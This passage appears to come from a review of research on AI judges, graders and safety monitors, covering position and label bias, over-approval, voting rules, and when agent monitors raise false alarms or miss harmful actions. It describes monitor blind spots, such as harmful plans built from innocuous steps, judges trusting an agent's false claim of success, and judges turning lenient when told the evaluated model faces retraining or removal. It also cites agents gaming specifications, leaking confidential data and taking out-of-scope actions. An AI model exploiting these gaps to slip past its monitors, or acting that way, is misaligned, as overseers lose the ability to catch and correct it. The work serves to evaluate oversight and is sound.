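| GPT-4o, explanations | Expert or unknown source | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| GPT-4o, stories | Human or language model | 78% | 62% | 16 points |
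| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | Human or language model | 83% | 61% | 22 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 2025 or 1950 | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

The larger shifts are unlikely to be due to chance, but a shift of 4 points on 100 pairs could easily be. These are net shifts, so a 30-point shift means at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed.

A date or author can be legitimate evidence about a factual explanation, since a text from 1950 may be out of date. That argument is weaker for stories, and the judge's instructions for explanations were to consider correctness and clarity.

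None of the judges' written reasons mentioned a label. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness, so someone who read only the reasons would not have found the cause. The prompt asked for just "a brief explanation", which left little room to mention every influence. But many judges return similarly short reasons, which makes those reasons a poor check for hidden cues.

Newer models may be less sensitive to some labels. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, attributing the worse answer to a famous model, or claiming that most people preferred it, changed only 1 to 6 verdicts per 100 among the 2026 language models. The typed models were more easily influenced, and a claimed majority changed up to 27 of their verdicts per 100. The tests did not cover dates or human authorship.

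An invented citation, by contrast, made the 2026 language models less likely to choose the answer that contained it. Adding one to the better answer changed between 26% and 35% of verdicts. Since the citations were fake and some implausible, the judges may have been right to count them against an answer.

### When surface features predict the correct label

Chen and colleagues, who ran the seven-judge study of overstated claims, found that surface form alone predicts 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. With two equally common labels, a rule with that accuracy would have a J between 0.10 and 0.34 without using the content of the answers.

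On the MT-Bench votes, the rule "pick the longer answer" would match people's choices about 70% of the time, and it would also pass an order-swap test. Chen and colleagues found that in RewardBench the shorter answer is more often the better one, so the same rule would do worse than chance there. Testing a judge on datasets with opposite length patterns can therefore reveal a reliance on length that testing on either one alone would miss.

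Position can leak the label in the same way. The first version of *JudgeSense*, which its authors withdrew, always put the correct answer first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. When the authors balanced the lengths of the answers, they accidentally made difficulty a clue instead. They now publish the scores of simple rules, such as always answering "A" or picking the longer answer, beside the benchmark. Unless a judge beats the best of these rules, its accuracy is little evidence that it uses the answers' content.

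### Does swapping the order fix the problem?

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge on both orders of the answers, keep the verdict if both runs pick the same answer and otherwise declare a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls. It also turns a judge that always picks slot A into one that always returns a tie, which is fairer to the two answers but is still a fixed verdict. The share of ties caused by disagreement between the two orders therefore needs to appear beside the final result.

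Soumik compared this remedy with a single run on two benchmarks. In one of them, LLMBar, one answer is clearly better but the other has superficially attractive features. The last column shows a different remedy, keeping one order but asking the judge to analyse the answers step by step before choosing.

| Judge | MT-Bench, single run | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, single run | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, step-by-step analysis |
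|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |

Swapping the order of the answers helped slightly on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar. The scoring explains much of this difference. Some MT-Bench comparisons have "tie" as the correct label, so extra ties can be counted as correct, but every tie on LLMBar counts as an error.

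Many of the correct verdicts that Soumik says the method discards on LLMBar were correct only because of the order of the answers. Suppose the judge picks the same slot in both orders on a share g of the pairs. It is right in exactly one of the two orders, so a single run with a random order gets about half of these pairs right. The swap rule turns them all into ties, so accuracy falls by g/2. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 11.1 points, so by this calculation position decided about 22% of its verdicts.

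The loss matters if the tie is final, because one answer was better. But if a person or a stronger judge reviews the ties, the swap has identified the cases that need attention.

A judge that returns probabilities can avoid most of these ties. In Zhang and colleagues' model, averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels b and leaves d, the preference based on content. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the typed models' probabilities over both orders, which also gives neither slot an advantage. Accuracy changed by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

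Instructions take less effort but are less dependable. Every prompt in Lukassen and colleagues' study told the judge to ignore the order of the answers, yet all eight typed models remained biased. Step-by-step analysis helped more in Soumik's tests, raising Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points. It also reduced that model's preference for markdown from +0.68 to +0.49, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60.

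Soumik also combined the two remedies, using a scoring guide, step-by-step analysis and both orders. This raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. Claude's share of ties was 12.5%, compared with 32.8% when Soumik only swapped the order, because its verdicts changed less often between the two orders.

Swapping the order of the answers alone changed the preference for markdown by at most 0.06, because each answer keeps its formatting when it moves. Soumik suggests converting both answers to the same format before judging. That would remove a real advantage when layout is part of the task, so whoever writes the criterion has to decide first whether formatting should count.

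## Do AI graders approve too readily?

A leaning towards approval helps all bad answers, unlike a preference for long answers, which helps some and hurts others. Many graders from 2024 and 2025 leaned towards approval, but the results from 2026 are more mixed. Graders of mathematical proofs and computer-use agents still tend to approve too much, while graders of short programs now make most of their mistakes by rejecting correct ones.

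### Fourteen judges of feedback on student programs

The most detailed evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who had 14 models judge feedback on 366 student programs. Most of the models approved over 96% of the good items but caught under 25% of the bad ones. The same models had written the feedback, so each also judged its own work. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, marking an item as bad if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that the student had not written.

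All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the bad items, and only 2% were caught by every judge.

Most judges therefore overestimated how good each model's feedback was. But the largest error was an underestimate. One judge put the share of good feedback from Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, while the experts put it at 92.8%.

### Why majority voting barely helps

Majority voting works when most judges are right about most items, but here most judges approved most bad items. If 14 judges each caught a bad item 25% of the time, independently of one another, and an item needed eight votes to pass, the panel would catch about 4% of the bad items. The real panel caught 19.2%, because its judges tended to catch the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones.

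Jain and colleagues also tried a *minority veto*, which rejects an item if at least 4 of the 14 judges flag it. This raised the catch rate to 30.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%.

A statistical model from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) helps explain both results. In this model, the chance of a correct verdict varies from item to item, and ρ measures how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. With an average catch rate of 25% and a ρ of 0.3, the model reproduces the share of bad items that every judge missed.

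| Bad items | Independent judges (ρ = 0) | Correlated judges (ρ = 0.3) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all 14 | 2% | 26% | 26% |
| Caught by the majority rule | 4% | 21% | 19.2% |
| Caught by the four-vote veto | 48% | 40% | 30.9% |

As the judges' errors overlap more, the result of any voting rule gets closer to the verdict of a single judge. The veto did worse than the model predicts, perhaps because the average catch rate was below 25%.

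Missing verdicts also affect the veto less than the majority rule. Under the majority rule, an unreadable reply counts against the item, because the item still needs eight votes to pass. With 9.7% of verdicts missing, the majority rule's estimate of a model's share of good feedback was wrong by up to 14.8 percentage points. Repairing the data cut the missing share to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points. The veto counts only explicit objections, so the repairs made little difference to it, and its largest error was 2.8 points.

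The veto's individual verdicts were less reliable than that small error suggests. Among 1,000 items, 75 of them bad, it would catch about 23 of the bad ones and wrongly reject about 42 good ones. It would pass 93.5% of the items, close to the 92.5% that are good, only because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The researchers also used the human labels to choose the threshold of four votes. On held-out data, with the missing verdicts left in, the largest error was 4.4 points.

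Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found a similar trade-off with three low-cost judges and 1,000 competition proofs. Majority voting passed 91.2% of the good proofs, more than any other rule. Requiring all three judges to approve made the approvals more reliable, but human graders would still have failed 14.5% of the approved proofs.

### Estimating each judge's error rates

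Instead of combining votes, Jain and colleagues also tried to measure each judge's leaning and correct for it. If a share g of a model's feedback is good, then

share passed = g × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − g) × (1 − catch rate).

For a model whose feedback has human labels, g is known, and comparing the verdicts with the labels gives the judge's two error rates. For a new model, the judge's error rates are known and g is the unknown:

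g = (share passed − 1 + catch rate) / J.

Dividing by J magnifies any error in the share passed. For a judge with a J of 0.21, a one-point error in that share becomes an error of almost five points in g. A judge with a fixed verdict has a J of zero, so we can't estimate g from its verdicts.

The researchers reduced the noise by fitting all the judges and models together. They had 196 observed pass rates, one for each pairing of a judge with a model, and 42 unknowns: a g for each of the 14 models and two error rates for each judge. Their software searched for the values that best reproduced the pass rates, with a penalty for departing from the human labels. The penalty weighted errors in the catch rate ten times as heavily as errors in the false-alarm rate.

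Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback made the method as accurate as the best voting rule, and labels for five models reduced the error to 1.2 points. The 1.2 points are an average, not a worst case, over six tests that each used five of the six labelled sets and tested on the sixth. The method also assumes that a judge makes the same kinds of error on every model's work. Even if that is true, the method corrects only the overall share of bad items and can't identify which items are bad.

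### Do newer graders still approve too much?

The judges in that study date from 2024 and 2025. Four studies from 2026 report both kinds of error on other tasks, mostly with newer models.

In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), seven models and human mathematicians graded the same AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked 27 models whether computer-use agents had completed their tasks, using 1,019 runs, 57% of which were failures. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an AI grader of legal answers with human graders. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six current models reviewed short programs, some with planted bugs.

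| Task | Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University proofs | GPT-5.2 Pro | 62% | about 9% | 0.53 |
| University proofs | DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 12% | 0.48 |
| University proofs | Llama 4 Maverick | 25% | about 2% | 0.23 |
| Computer-use runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Computer-use runs | Qwen3-VL-30B | 46% | 0.2% | 0.46 |
| Legal answers | AI grader | 97% | 15% | 0.82 |
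| Short programs | Average of six models | 99% | 11% | 0.88 |

The two approximate false-alarm rates were calculated from the judges' overall pass rates. Llama 4 Maverick's error rates are close to those of a typical judge in the student-feedback study. Even GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the flawed proofs, although some of these had only a subtle gap.

Across the 27 judges of computer-use runs, wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. More of the runs were failures than successes, so equal error rates would have produced a ratio of about 1.3 to one. The rest of the imbalance arose because most judges leaned towards approval. A few leaned the other way. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rejected 19% of the successful runs.

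Sun and colleagues also built a harder subset of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed. On this subset, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 70% of the failures and wrongly rejected 30% of the successes. Qwen3-VL-30B rejected 1.5% of the failures and 1.2% of the successes, which is practically a fixed verdict, although its J on the full set was 0.46.

Voting added little on this task too. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. For 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

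### Graders that are too strict

The strictest graders in recent studies were models reviewing code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models whether programs met their written requirements. Farrag calculates that five models rejected an average of 41.9% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 60.7% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix.

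Farrag repeated the test with newer models and found much lower rates, 10.6% for a verdict alone and 16.0% with an explanation and fix. Many of these rejections were justified. In one of the original benchmarks, the test code defined its checks but never ran them. Even after an audit, 79 of the supposedly correct programs had real defects. With corrected labels, the false-alarm rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. These rates may be slightly too low, because the search for defects concentrated on programs that a judge had rejected.

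The models also differed widely in how often they rejected correct programs. Before the final correction, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of them when it gave only a verdict, and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Farrag also describes RTLReview-Bench, in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs.

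Some graders are too strict because they penalize answers that lack a particular wording or level of detail. The legal grader sometimes failed answers that were correct but less specific than the official one. Wahi describes an agent that correctly flagged an invalid contract clause but failed because its reason differed from the reference reason. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than mathematicians did, on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because they penalized proofs for omitting steps that experts leave out. Llama 4 Maverick, however, scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high. A grader's average error can hide strictness in one subject and leniency in another.

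AI reviewers of scientific papers also raise unfounded objections. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged between 14% and 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms to be wrong or unclear, compared with 8% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 21% for the worst. They also noted that the AI reviewers exaggerated minor problems. But the prompt asked for up to five criticisms, not a pass-or-fail verdict, so the results don't show whether these models would reject too many papers.

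### Does a judge soften when it knows the consequences?

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge becomes more lenient when told the consequences of its verdict. They asked three open models to label the same 1,520 responses, ranging from safe answers and refusals to clearly harmful text, as safe or unsafe. Only the judge's instructions changed. One version gave no context. The other three each added a short message about the model under evaluation, saying that low scores would lead to its retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

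The largest reliable shift was towards leniency. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of one set of borderline harmful responses when given no context, but 23.3% when the message mentioned release to millions. The researchers had expected that message to make judges stricter. It did so on a second set of borderline responses, where the same judge's rate rose by 2.4 percentage points.

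Most shifts were small. For the nine combinations of judge and message, the paper reports average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points on the two safety benchmarks, but its detailed results average to falls of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of the 72 comparisons in those detailed results, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 didn't move.

The cause of the shift is also unclear. Each message stating a consequence began by announcing important context about the evaluation. The version without context had no such announcement, so the announcement itself may have caused part of the shift. A control message with the same announcement but no consequence would separate the two effects.

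Flagging less did not always make a model a worse judge. On one benchmark, the retraining message made Qwen2.5-72B flag 1.3 percentage points fewer of the clearly harmful responses and 2.7 points fewer of the safe ones. Its J on those two groups rose slightly, from 0.86 to 0.87, so the message raised its threshold for flagging without making it worse at telling them apart.

The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences. They found none in 4,560 verdicts and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the influence. But their search terms included "production", "permanently" and "consequence", which should appear occasionally in any long discussion of harmful requests. With no matches at all, the search may have failed, or the software may not have recorded the reasoning properly.

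### Why do graders over-approve?

**Inability to solve the task.** A grader that can't solve a problem may not notice what is wrong with a plausible solution. This fits the 2026 results, in which catch rates were high on short programs and much lower on university proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues found that graders were most generous in combinatorics, where the models that wrote the proofs also struggled most. But inability explains why graders make errors better than it explains why those errors favor approval, because a judge that can't tell good work from bad could just as easily reject everything. Being good at a task doesn't guarantee good grading either. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best writers of student feedback but missed almost half of the bad feedback.

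**Acceptance of the answer's framing.** A failed computer-use run often ends with the agent announcing success, and Sun and colleagues argue that judges accept this claim. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as rerunning the judge. The judges clearly relied on the agent's account, but removing it lowered their accuracy by 7.2 points, so the account helped them more than it misled them. Removing only the closing claim of success would better test whether judges accept it. Among the graders of proofs, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were about 0.17 and 0.16, which account for only about 3% of the variation in scores.

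The clearest causal evidence concerns how many of the worked examples in a judge's prompt are rejections. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Llama 3.1 8B judged the same 200 answers to questions about videos with different sets of four examples. With two approvals and two rejections, the model caught 54% to 62% of the answers that people had rejected. With three approvals and one rejection, it caught 24%, and its false-alarm rate fell from over 30% to 6%. Those rates are similar to those of the typical judge of student feedback. With one approval and three rejections, the model's approval rate was within two percentage points of the human rate.

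The experiment used one small model from 2024 and one set of examples for each imbalance, and the approval-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. It shows that examples can produce strong over-approval, but not how often they do. Jain and colleagues print one worked example from their judges' prompt, and its verdict is "valid". They didn't test whether a rejected example would have changed their results.

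**Training to agree.** Developers train chatbots on human ratings, which may teach them to please people and avoid conflict. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a reason why even a message about wider release made judges more lenient. But a simple habit of approving would make code reviewers lenient too, and they aren't. Farrag suggests more broadly that models accept the premise of a request, so a model asked to find and fix a bug assumes there is one. That would explain both kinds of error, but none of these studies compared the same model before and after training on human ratings.

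Training can at least change how readily a grader approves. Sun and colleagues trained two open models on about 100,000 judged runs, with a second stage that targeted false claims of success. The larger model missed 14% of the failures and wrongly rejected 15% of the successes, so its two error rates were nearly equal.

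## Do safety monitors flag too readily?

Some monitors flag nearly everything, others pass nearly everything, and the same model can do either depending on the test. In recent studies, monitors flagged too much when they had to approve several planned actions without seeing any results, or when they had been trained on a different kind of text. They passed too much when each step of a harmful plan looked harmless on its own, or when they had no information about what the agent was allowed to change.

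### One wrong action, with up to eight in view

Han and colleagues measured how a monitor's verdicts change with the number of planned actions it reviews at once. They used the paired retail plans described earlier, in which a single change to the shop's records is correct in the clean version and wrong in the bad one. The shop's software would have accepted all 200 wrong changes. Half got a detail wrong, such as the item to exchange. Another 30% were changes the customer had not requested, and 20% affected a different customer.

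The monitor judged the two versions in separate calls, each showing 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 planned actions. The action that differed always came last. When a call showed one planned action, it included the earlier steps as history, with their results. When it showed eight, the seven preceding steps appeared only as plans, as they would if the monitor had to approve a whole batch in advance.

| Actions in view | Llama 3.3 70B, catch rate | Llama, false-alarm rate | Llama, J | Claude Opus 4.8, catch rate | Claude, false-alarm rate | Claude, J |
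|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 0.953 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 | 100% | 19.4% | 0.806 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 | 100% | 32.3% | 0.677 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 | 100% | 74.2% | 0.258 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

When shown eight actions, Llama, the study's main monitor, rejected 29 of the 31 clean plans, and the other five monitors rejected all 31. J was highest at one or two actions for all six monitors, although Llama seems to improve as it is shown more actions if judged by its catch rate alone.

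Llama did better with two actions than with one. When given a single action, it often reported mismatches that did not exist. In one case it rejected an exchange even though the requested and proposed items were identical.

A second test used AppWorld, a set of tasks in which agents work across several apps, and included 200 clean plans. J again peaked at one or two actions. At eight actions, the monitors rejected between 70% and 95% of the clean plans, and J was between 0.05 and 0.29.

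### Missing results or a longer prompt?

To find the cause, the researchers ran the retail plans and gave Llama the results of the earlier actions. With eight actions in view, its false-alarm rate fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and J rose from 0.035 to 0.490. Adding meaningless text instead left the false-alarm rate at 96.8%, so the longer prompt did not explain the improvement. Most of the false alarms came from the missing results.

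A real monitor can't have these results, because the actions have not run yet. Using predicted results instead removed almost none of the rise in false alarms at eight actions. In AppWorld, even the real results removed only 38% of the rise, perhaps because 44% of those results were empty.

The monitor's instructions already ruled out treating a missing result as evidence of an error and required every rejection to name a specific fault. Llama still rejected a correct exchange because the order "has not been observed yet".

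The monitors also gave each plan a probability of error, which helps distinguish a shift in their threshold from a loss of information. Both occurred in the retail test. As the number of actions rose from two to eight, AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.61 for Llama and from 0.99 to 0.79 for Claude, so their scores ranked the plans less accurately. But Claude rejected every plan at eight actions even though its AUC was still well above chance.

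In AppWorld, Claude's AUC was 0.87 at both lengths. Its J at eight actions was 0.29 with its own verdicts but 0.59 with a threshold chosen on other tasks, so most of its loss there came from the threshold. Choosing a threshold this way did little for Qwen 2.5 72B, whose J at eight actions reached only 0.07.

The design has several limits:

- **Few clean plans.** The 31 clean retail plans came from 17 tasks, and a single verdict changes the false-alarm rate by three percentage points. The collapse at eight actions is too large for this to matter, but the exact peak is uncertain.
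- **Reference plans.** The clean plans were reference solutions, and monitors objected less to correct actions that a model had drafted. Llama flagged 9% of those when it saw one action, compared with 42% of the reference actions. False alarms still rose with the number of actions in view.
- **Position of the error.** The error always came last, where monitors caught it most often. When the researchers moved it to the fourth of eight places, the catch rate of Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 100% to 24%.
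- **Planted errors.** A small set of natural errors pointed to the same rise in catch rate, but chance could explain that rise, and the set did not confirm the peak in J.

### Does it help to see past actions?

A monitor can also look back at actions that have already run. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tested this on traces of agents doing office and technical tasks. A trace counted as a violation if, for example, the agent read confidential data and then sent it outside the organisation. Claude Haiku judged each step, either with no memory or with the three most recent actions in view.

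The longer view raised detection from 52.6% to 57.9% (two more of the 38 violations) and false alarms from 38.2% to 47.1% (three more of the 34 safe traces), so J fell from 0.14 to 0.11. These changes are consistent with a monitor that flags more traces without getting better at telling violations from safe traces, but chance could easily explain them.

Repeated checks probably contributed to the high false-alarm rates. The average trace had 8.3 steps. If one flagged step is enough to flag a trace, a false-alarm rate of only 5.6% per step would produce a rate of 38% per trace.

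The paper's own monitor uses the type of task and what happened in earlier traces to estimate each trace's risk, without asking a language model for a verdict. It caught 94.7% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%, but the type of task nearly determined the right answer. All communication traces and 80% of data-handling traces ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of technical traces.

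With those proportions, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling trace would match the monitor's rates exactly, catching 36 of the 38 violations and raising false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe traces. The monitor's results are therefore no evidence that it can tell safe traces from unsafe ones within a type of task.

Anthropic reports that its monitor blocked planted dangerous commands at about the same rate however long the session had lasted. That suggests a long history doesn't weaken detection, but the experiment didn't measure whether false alarms rose.

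### Deferral as a third verdict

Han and colleagues also tried letting the monitor defer, instead of passing or flagging a plan, when it lacked information. With eight actions in view, deferrals replaced many of the rejections, but the monitor did not regain its ability to tell clean plans from others. Of the 19 deferrals on clean plans, 18 cited a missing result. Such a deferral is more useful than a false accusation because it identifies what to supply.

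Deferral also makes J easier to misread. Suppose a monitor defers on 90 of 100 bad plans and 90 of 100 clean ones, and judges the rest correctly. J is 1 on the plans it decides, but the monitor has caught only 10% of the bad plans. An evaluator therefore needs the separate deferral rates for bad and clean plans, as well as J on the decided plans. If the two rates are equal, a deferral gives no information about whether a plan is bad.

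According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked agent is first told why and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code defers to a person. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry, which makes a bias towards flagging easier to tolerate.

### The leaning depends on the subject

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same task, but only one contains misbehaviour, which is either breaking safety rules, giving in to a suggested wrong answer (sycophancy), or exploiting a loophole in how the task is scored (specification gaming).

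| Monitor | Safety violations: catch / false alarms | Sycophancy: catch / false alarms | Specification gaming: catch / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99% / 47% | 67% / 21% | 90% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% / 40% | 76% / 18% | 79% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% / 52% | 51% / 14% | 62% / 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% / 29% | 71% / 25% | 82% / 50% |

Qwen3-14B flagged 52% of the harmless responses in the safety tasks but only 14% in the sycophancy tasks. Its J was almost the same on both (0.34 and 0.37), so its threshold differed much more than its discrimination. An alarming topic may prompt a flag regardless of what the response contains, while a wrong answer that someone suggested looks like ordinary text.

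Some of the flags counted as false alarms on safety questions may be correct. The "harmless" responses to those questions were the ones people preferred in a pair, and the preferred response could still be harmful.

Among the 22 models, the ones that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Differences in threshold would produce this pattern, but if the models had differed only in threshold, the correlation would probably have been much stronger.

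Guard models, which developers train to flag unsafe text, can misclassify text that is unlike their training data. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security system for agents that includes a classifier trained on prompt injections (text that tries to hijack a model). With every check switched on, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of those blocks by labelling ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, as injections. It did so with a confidence of 1.00, so raising the threshold can't fix these errors. The default set-up, which sends those types of action to a language model instead, blocked none of the 50.

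### Monitors that pass too much

Guard models can also lean heavily towards passing. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 action plans, half of which have a hidden unethical aim. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, a university publishes admission criteria, revises their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors, all to favour candidates it has already chosen.

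The benchmark scores monitors by F1. When half of the items are bad,

F1 = 2 × catch rate / (1 + catch rate + false-alarm rate).

A monitor that flags everything scores 2/3, or 0.667. Qwen3-0.6B scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, and Gemma 3 4B scored between 0.664 and 0.668, so both probably flagged nearly every plan. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard, a guard model, scored only 0.175 to 0.261. The formula implies that they caught roughly 10% to 18% of the unethical plans, provided they flagged ethical plans no more often than unethical ones.

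It may be reasonable for a guard model to pass these plans, because its usual job is to judge what a text already contains, and this task requires predicting what comes next. People can do the task fairly well, with an average F1 of 0.907, although that average excludes annotators who scored below 0.3.

Approval monitors in coding agents have also approved too many actions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests didn't make clear which jobs or files the agent was allowed to touch.

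| Product | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 0.09 |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | −0.03 |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | −0.11 |

None of the three monitors blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Codex came close to always approving. Claude Code's monitor blocked over a third of the authorised actions, although Anthropic had measured a false-alarm rate of only 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its staff. The model behind the monitor had changed between the two tests, but the actions tested were also very different. Most everyday actions are routine, while this benchmark concentrates on actions where it is unclear what the user has permitted.

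The labels account for much of the poor result. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was not in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. The monitors could not have inferred, for example, that the user wanted to delete only their own files.

### What changes discrimination?

Developers try to improve monitors with new instructions, more reasoning, extra training or a larger model, and the table shows several such changes. The false-alarm rates in the reasoning-mode rows are approximate because they are calculated from the miss rates and precision that *PreAct-Bench* reports for a base rate of 8%.

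| Change | Monitor | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must quote evidence | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% → 93% | 36% → 58% | 0.49 → 0.35 |
| Must quote evidence | Qwen3-14B | 70% → 80% | 39% → 36% | 0.31 → 0.44 |
| Reasoning mode | Qwen3-8B | 68% → 56% | 7% → 1% | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| Reasoning mode | Qwen3-30B | 73% → 48% | 0.8% → 0.6% | 0.72 → 0.47 |
| Second look with reasoning | Claude Code | 93% → 83% | 8.5% → 0.4% | 0.85 → 0.83 |
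| Trained on insecure code, tested on specification gaming in code | Qwen3-8B | 57% → 10% | 47% → 1% | 0.10 → 0.09 |
| Told what the agent may change | Claude Code | 33% → 92% | 42% → 2% | −0.09 → 0.90 |
| Given examples for each rule | Jev 1.14 | 89% → 98% | 2.5% → 0.8% | 0.87 → 0.97 |

**Instructions on how to judge** mostly moved the threshold for flagging. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, one prompt required the monitor to quote evidence, be conservative and report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient. Three of the four models in the detailed comparison nevertheless flagged more harmless responses. The monitor also had to identify any feature that could reduce safety, which may have broadened what it counted as misbehaviour. The fourth model, Qwen3-14B, flagged fewer harmless responses and missed less misbehaviour. In the retail test by Han and colleagues, adding worked examples made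 the monitor accept more plans but did not make its verdicts better calibrated.

**Rules about what is allowed** made monitors much better at telling out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Yang, Zhou and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could affect. On the same recorded actions, all three products then blocked 74% to 92% of the out-of-scope actions and only 2% to 3% of the authorised ones. The added sentences came from the same rules as the labels, so the test shows what monitors can do with complete instructions, which users may not write.

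A monitor may recognise that an action breaks a rule and still approve it. When the rules were stated, Codex rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. For 15 of those 16, its reasons included that the action was reversible or small.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) found a similar benefit from examples of what each rule covers and excludes. Beno's company develops a tool of this kind. The examples raised the catch rate of all 23 models tested and lowered the false-alarm rate of 21. Part of the gain arose because the examples spelled out distinctions that the labellers had used but the one-sentence rules had left out.

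Beno's monitors checked every action against 23 rules, and a single false alarm was enough to interrupt the agent. With a 2.5% false-alarm rate per rule, a monitor would interrupt 44% of harmless actions if its errors were independent. Jev 1.14, a typed decision model, interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions, and the examples cut this to 4.8%.

Reasoning made several monitors flag less often. For Qwen3-8B, this looks mainly like a change of threshold. Qwen3-30B made a third fewer catches, but its already very low false-alarm rate hardly fell, so its discrimination probably got worse. In an analysis of their written reasoning, the Qwen3 models often trusted formal procedures or judged each step in isolation.

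Claude Code's monitor is deliberately quick to flag at first. Its first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err towards blocking, and a second stage then reasons about only the flagged actions. The second stage can remove flags but not add them, so neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate can rise. If the first stage had simply raised its threshold until false alarms fell to 0.4%, it would have caught about 59% of dangerous actions, assuming that scores for safe and dangerous actions follow normal curves of equal spread. The measured catch rate was 83%, which suggests that reasoning helped the monitor tell dangerous actions from safe ones. But that figure is based on 52 dangerous actions, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%.

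Extra training helped most on the kind of misbehaviour it covered. After training on insecure code, Qwen3-8B caught 99.7% of new examples with a false-alarm rate of 3%. On specification gaming in code, the same training took a monitor from flagging about half of all examples to passing nearly all of them, while J stayed at about 0.1.

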